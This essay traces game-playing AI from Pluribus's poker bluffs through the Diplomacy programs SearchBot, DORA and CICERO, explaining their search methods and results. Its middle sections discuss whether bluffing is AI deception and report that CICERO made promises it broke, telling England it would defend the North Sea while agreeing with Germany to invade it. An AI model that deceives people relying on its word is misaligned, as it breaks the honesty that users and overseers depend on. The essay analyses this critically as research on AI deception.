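This is zero when *b* is one third, which means one bluff for every two strong hands. Calling and folding are then equally good for the other player, and the bettor wins an average of $100 per bet either way. If the bettor bluffs less often, the other player should always fold, and the strong hands win nothing extra. If the bettor bluffs more often, the other player should always call.

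The caller makes a similar calculation. If they call half the time, a bluff wins the $100 pot half the time and loses $100 the other half, so it earns nothing on average. The bettor's extra profit comes from strong hands, because an opponent who has to call half the time often pays them off.

For a bet of *B* into a pot of *P*, the right share of bluffs among those bets is *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). This formula holds only for two players on the last round, when the bettor has either a sure winner or a sure loser. With a third player in the hand, both opponents have to fold for a bluff to work, and each opponent's best response depends on what the other will do. Pluribus got its bluffing frequencies from self-play and search rather than from a formula.

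Hernandez (2019), in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, describes a large bluff that Pluribus made with the ace and two of clubs. It raised to $250 and two players called, making the pot $800. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, the five of diamonds and the king of clubs. Pluribus had no pair, but it bet $800. One player folded and the other, Loeliger, called. The next card was a three, which left Pluribus needing a four for a straight. It bet $2,400, and Loeliger called again. The last card was an eight. Pluribus bet its remaining $6,550 into a pot of $7,200, and Loeliger folded a pair of kings that would have won.

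By then only two players were left, so the formula gives a rough guide, which is that about 32% of such bets should be bluffs. Loeliger had to risk $6,550 to win $13,750, and Pluribus's bluff needed to work about 48% of the time to break even. A single hand is not enough to judge whether Pluribus bluffed at the right rate in such spots, but this one shows why a correct fold can look foolish once the cards are known.

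Pluribus won $3,750 in that hand, $3,450 of it from Loeliger, and everyone started the next one with $10,000 again, so the article's subheading is wrong to say that the program "wiped out five human poker players with one lousy hand". Synced's *'An Absolute Monster Bluffer'* (2019) took its headline from Les, who used the phrase to describe the program. He said that it constantly put him under pressure and that he knew it could well be bluffing.

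Brown described the same behaviour less dramatically, telling Hernandez that people think of bluffing as a very human skill that involves looking into the other person's eyes, but "It's really about math". Facebook's announcement likewise described bluffing as a matter of balancing the probability of a bluff against that of a bet with a strong hand. Elias thought the program's main strength was its ability to consistently mix its actions at random, which most people cannot do. This fits with what Les said, because a well-balanced bluffer is hard to play against even for someone who knows exactly how often it bluffs.

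### Is a bluff deception?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, list Pluribus among the AI systems that have learned to deceive people. They define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some goal other than truth. Their evidence is a video of a hand in which Pluribus did not have the best cards but made a large bet that would usually signal a strong hand, and the other players folded. They add that this ability helped Pluribus become the first superhuman program at "heads-up" no-limit hold'em, which is a mistake because heads-up poker has two players and Pluribus played six-player games.

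Park, Goldstein and colleagues deliberately left intentions out of their definition. They argue that it is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs and goals, and that what matters for managing risk is whether a system's behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. Most people would call a poker bluff deceptive in that sense. When they published the paper in *Patterns* in 2024, they kept the heads-up mistake but added that the word "systematic" is subjective, so they would use the definition more as a guide than as a strict standard.

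Pluribus is a difficult case for the definition. A bet asserts nothing, and the rules do not require it to match the player's cards. In the $100 example, an opponent who knows that a third of the bets are bluffs correctly believes that a bet means a strong hand two times in three. That opponent has no false belief about the bets over many hands, but the bettor still profits from their uncertainty. A particular bluff, though, may still make the opponent more confident of something untrue. The human players also did not know how often Pluribus bluffed, so some may have misjudged it.

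Pluribus tracked what an outside observer could infer about its cards, so its bluffs took some account of what others might believe. But the tracking served to keep its play hard to read, not to give an opponent a particular false belief.

Several academics responded to the *Patterns* paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* (2024). Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh said that AI systems have no concept or intention of deceiving. He added that the rules of poker allow bluffing and that players know they might be deceived. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the paper's argument convincing given its definition of deception, and thought it unsurprising that programs learn to deceive in games that reward it. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London objected that the paper left out the people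 who set the goals. He argued that a system that optimizes for a game that rewards deceit is doing what its designers built it to do, so they share the responsibility.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "deception", since Cohn and Rovatsos could agree on everything Pluribus did and still differ on whether to call it that. Rovatsos's point about consent is more useful. Everyone at the table had agreed to a game in which bets can mislead, so Pluribus's bluffs are little evidence of whether an AI system would mislead people who were relying on it to be honest. CICERO, which made promises to other players in plain English, is a more direct test. Surveys have continued to treat poker bluffs as deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues', defines a bluff as deliberately exaggerating one's capabilities and gives Texas hold'em as an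 example. But a poker player exaggerates the strength of a hand, and the word "deliberately" brings back the question of intention that Park and colleagues had tried to avoid.

### Code, licenses and credit

Brown and Sandholm published the hands and a step-by-step description of the main algorithms, but not the program itself. They wrote that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits because people play poker for money. Scientific American reported a more specific concern, that the code would probably have helped superhuman programs spread through online poker.

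The decision also left the program's commercial value in private hands. Sandholm had founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, with exclusive licenses to game-solving technology from his Carnegie Mellon laboratory. Strategic Machine applies it to poker, other gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applies it to defense and intelligence. Brown and Sandholm both declared ownership interests in the companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), the poker-specific code the university and Facebook wrote together would not be used for defense, but either side could use it for anything else. This restriction did not cover the older code, which Strategy Robot had already licensed. Facebook said it had no immediate plans to commercialize the work.

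According to the declaration of interests in the *Science* paper, earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory made up "the bulk of the code in Pluribus". The National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office funded the university's research, and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center provided the computer that trained the blueprint. Facebook employed Brown, who wrote the code, and paid the players. News coverage nevertheless often treated Pluribus as Facebook's program, and Park and colleagues' summary describes it as "created by Meta".

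## 2019 to 2022 and after: what the Diplomacy project kept and replaced

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers, and a player who holds 18 supply centers wins. Each player starts with three or four units (armies and fleets). On each turn, the players talk in private, write an order for every unit, and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. One unit cannot push out another without support, so players need allies, but their promises are not binding.

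Diplomacy players can see the whole board, but they don't know what orders the others are about to give or what the others have said to one another.

Many Diplomacy games end in a draw. Under a common scoring rule, each player's share is the square of their number of supply centers, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so Diplomacy is zero-sum, like poker. The average score is 14.3%. Unlike in poker, two Diplomacy players can gain a great deal by working together against the rest.

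Brown told No Priors that after Pluribus, in 2019, some researchers suggested Hanabi, Werewolf or Settlers of Catan as the next game. But programs had just beaten experts at StarCraft II and Dota 2, and Brown thought five people could build a program that mastered Catan in a year. He wanted a game that would require new methods, and a program that negotiated with people in ordinary language still sounded like science fiction. There was also a known theoretical risk, since Facebook had warned when it announced Pluribus that existing self-play algorithms can fail even in "very simple coordination games".

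### SearchBot: poker search with a human blueprint

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, the group's first Diplomacy program. It played the no-press version, in which players may not exchange messages. SearchBot kept much of the design of Pluribus, including a blueprint that it refined by searching during play. The search used regret matching, gave later iterations more weight, and took its action from the last iteration.

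Brown and Sandholm had defended playing the last strategy from a run in poker by arguing that opponents could not predict it. Gray and colleagues tested this argument on Diplomacy's opening turn. The last strategy from a single run was about 14 times as exploitable as the average strategy from a run. But an opponent doesn't know which random numbers the program will use, so they in effect face a mixture of the last strategies from many possible runs. Over 1,024 runs, that mixture was less exploitable than the average strategy from one run.

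SearchBot used a new kind of blueprint, a neural network trained to imitate people in 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, whereas Pluribus had learned without any hands played by humans. The network learned its moves only from players with above-average ratings. When a program needs allies, its search has to predict what people will actually do, including people who are losing.

A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units can have over 100 trillion combinations of orders. SearchBot usually considered only the most likely combinations under the blueprint, five per unit. Even if each of the seven players has only 15 options, a turn has 171 million possible outcomes. On each iteration, the search therefore drew one option at random for each player and compared each player's 15 options against the others' draws, which took only 105 evaluations.

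The Diplomacy search looked just one turn ahead. It then assumed that everyone would follow the blueprint for two or three more rounds of moves, after which a neural network estimated the final scores. Pluribus had let each player choose among four continuation strategies because assuming a single one can make a poker search easy to exploit. That assumption is less dangerous in no-press Diplomacy, where players reveal all their orders at the end of each turn and have no private information that carries over to the next.

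SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and scored 26.6% ± 3.2%, compared with the average of 14.3%. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 rated no-press players. The developers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of games, so the score covers several versions of the bot.

The developers also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one human played against six copies of a program, with 35 games per program. The humans' average score was 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot, which added search. The drop is more impressive because they faced SearchBot last, when they had the most practice. But the sample is small, and their entire score against SearchBot came from the five of the 35 games in which they played France.

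A trained opponent did better. SearchBot was too slow to train against directly, so Gray and colleagues built a faster imitation and trained a program to exploit it. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, compared with at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint. SearchBot was probably harder to exploit than its imitation, but how much harder is unknown.

SearchBot was weakest late in the game. When one power was about to win and the others needed to unite, it sometimes kept attacking its potential allies. One reason was that its short list of likely actions might not include any that would prevent the loss. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who later joined the CICERO team, gave SearchBot nine out of ten for one game as Germany and three for a game as Italy, in which he thought it lacked patience.

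### DORA: self-play without human data

The next step was to train without human games, as Brown and Sandholm had done in poker. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* with a program called DORA. It started with random networks and improved through self-play, using regret matching to solve each turn. To find good orders among so many, it also made small local changes to orders that already looked promising.

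In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time. A program can therefore beat the best humans and still have serious weaknesses they haven't found, so Pluribus may have had some too, even though the professionals found none.

With seven players, DORA's results depended on who else was playing:

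| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7% |

SearchBot did terribly among DORAs, but DORA was slightly below average among SearchBots. In the last two rows, two training runs that differed only in their random numbers played each other, and both scored well below the roughly 14.3% expected if self-play had found the best way to play. This suggests that each had learned its own conventions.

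This is the problem of the Lemonade Stand game on a larger scale. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies may have several equally good ways to attack, but they have to pick the same one. A program trained only with its own copies learns what those copies will do, and people may do something else. The result also makes the test with Moore and Fried harder to interpret, since six copies of SearchBot may have been difficult to face partly because they coordinated well with each other.

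Bakhtin and colleagues contrasted this with six-player poker, where players have little chance to cooperate and self-play from scratch had been enough.

### Human-regularized search

A program trained only to imitate people copies their mistakes, but one trained only against itself may become worse at predicting what people will do. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues had proposed a compromise called piKL, a form of human-regularized search, which penalizes straying from a model of how humans play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL and used it in self-play.

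Let τ(a) be the probability that the human model gives to action a, and Q(a) the action's expected value given what the other players are likely to do. The search chooses probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the average value of the player's strategy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if π and τ are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The best probabilities are

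π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose an action worth 0 80% of the time and an action worth 1 the other 20%. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The program chooses the better action about twice as often as people do, but still less than half the time.

This mixture has a value of 0.405 and a penalty of 0.109, for a score of about 0.30. Copying people exactly would score 0.20, and always choosing the second action would score 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. With λ = 10, the second action's probability rises only from 20% to 21.6%, while with λ = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%. An action with zero probability in the human model stays at zero, whatever its value.

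In a real game, Q(a) changes with the other players' strategies, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for every player over many iterations. It uses a variant of hedge, which weights actions by the exponential of their average past value. Hedge replaced regret matching, which Pluribus, SearchBot and DORA had used.

The new program, Diplodocus, modeled a population of players, some close to the human model and others more intent on winning. On most turns it drew their λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, and used 0.0001 for itself. It therefore modeled others as playing somewhat like people, but was almost free to choose its own best reply. Bakhtin and colleagues also ran this search during self-play and kept the human model fixed so that training could not drift away from it.

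In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% ± 4% and 26% ± 4%, clearly ahead of DORA at 13% ± 3%. A program trained to play the best reply to the human model scored 23% ± 4%, so the tournament alone doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than this simpler approach. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution that it doesn't prove Diplodocus is stronger than the best humans.

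### The planner inside CICERO

CICERO added conversation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and a separate planner that decides what to do. They trained the language model on general internet text and then on messages from 40,408 games. Sandholm did not co-write this paper or the three earlier Diplomacy papers.

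At each point in a negotiation, CICERO first predicted each player's likely orders from the board and from its conversation with that player. These predictions took the place of τ. A version of piKL then adjusted them to account for each player's interests. If England promised to withdraw, for example, the initial prediction would give withdrawal a higher probability, but piKL would also factor in how much England could gain by attacking. CICERO had no separate lie detector for incoming messages during play.

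The planner then chose CICERO's own orders as a reply to these predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation. It passed those orders to the language model, together with the orders it was trying to get from the other player. The language model wrote a message to fit these two sets of orders, which are called an "intent" in the paper. Filters removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or revealed too much. CICERO planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

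The plan made CICERO's messages more consistent with its intended orders. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but not the plan.

The table shows how far the search had moved from poker.

| | Pluribus | SearchBot | CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Self-play from scratch | Imitation of human moves | Imitation of human moves, given the conversation |
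| Search method | CFR | Regret matching | piKL |
| Search depth | End of the betting round or hand, in most cases | One turn | One turn |
| Beyond the search | Four continuation strategies | Blueprint, then a neural estimate | Neural estimate from human-regularized self-play |
| Action played | From the last iteration | From the last iteration | Best reply to predicted play, with a small penalty |

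CICERO still computed a better strategy during play and learned partly from self-play, but Brown told No Priors that the approach was "very different from what we previously did in poker".

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games against 82 opponents in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, which left 74.2% for the six opponents in each game, or an average of 12.4% each. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. These results support the paper's claim of human-level play, but not the term "superhuman", which Facebook had used for Pluribus. The short turns may have helped hide the program's mistakes, since people make similar ones when they are rushed.

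### A promise is not a bet

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's messages so that it would be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. The main safeguard was to base its messages on the orders it intended to give that turn. It could still withhold a plan, and one filter discarded messages that would hurt its position too much by revealing its intentions.

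Park and colleagues, who had counted poker bluffs as deception, disputed the claim that CICERO was honest. In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack.

This is a stronger case of deception than anything Pluribus did. CICERO told England what it would do, and England could compare that with what happened, whereas a large bet in poker is not a statement about a player's cards. Everyone had agreed to a game in which players lie, but a player who makes a promise is still asking someone to believe it. A few examples cannot show how often CICERO broke its word, so they don't refute the claim that it was "largely" honest, but they do show that the safeguards did not make it reliably honest.

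The design let CICERO write a message that matched its plan and then change the plan after talking to someone else. The planner gave the language model orders only for the current turn, while orders for later turns came from a model that imitated people. CICERO could therefore make a sincere-sounding promise about next year that was not based on any strategic decision. It also did not account for how breaking a promise might damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

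### From games to reasoning models

After CICERO, Brown argued that language models lacked the time to think that had helped poker programs. In February 2023 he told Imbue that researchers kept increasing the computation used for training, while the amount used for each answer stayed fixed. He called the searches in poker and Go "relatively domain specific" and wanted a general method.

On No Priors he made the case partly on cost. Training a leading model then cost perhaps $50 million, and he thought developers could raise that about a hundredfold before it became unrealistic. An answer cost about a penny, which left far more room to increase spending on each answer. He said a Go network without search would need about 100,000 times more scaling to match one with search, the same figure he gave for poker.

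Brown had moved to OpenAI by October 2023, when a Stanford notice for his talk *CICERO* listed him as a research scientist at the company. In the interview *Noam Brown*, published in September 2026, Patel (2026) introduces him as one of the foundational contributors to what became o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long line of thought before they answer. Brown said in the interview that they do better on basically any reasoning test the longer they think, but that people won't wait years for a reply. He proposed having many copies work in parallel, which is less efficient but faster.

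OpenAI had just used about 10,000 such agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of the interview, Brown credited the agents' teamwork with at most 10% of the result and said the main reason was a very strong general model. He had not expected a problem of this rank to be solved until around 2028.

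Brown had made a bolder forecast on No Priors, recorded after CICERO's release in November 2022, while he was still at Meta. He said it didn't seem crazy that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, within five years if someone solved reasoning in a truly general way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof within that period, on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

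The proof bears out Brown's forecast, but it doesn't show that the methods behind it came from poker. Anthropic built Claude, while Brown works at OpenAI, and success at mathematics isn't evidence that a model uses regret matching or looks for an equilibrium. Brown drew a more general connection, that a program can do better if it spends more computation on the problem it is solving.
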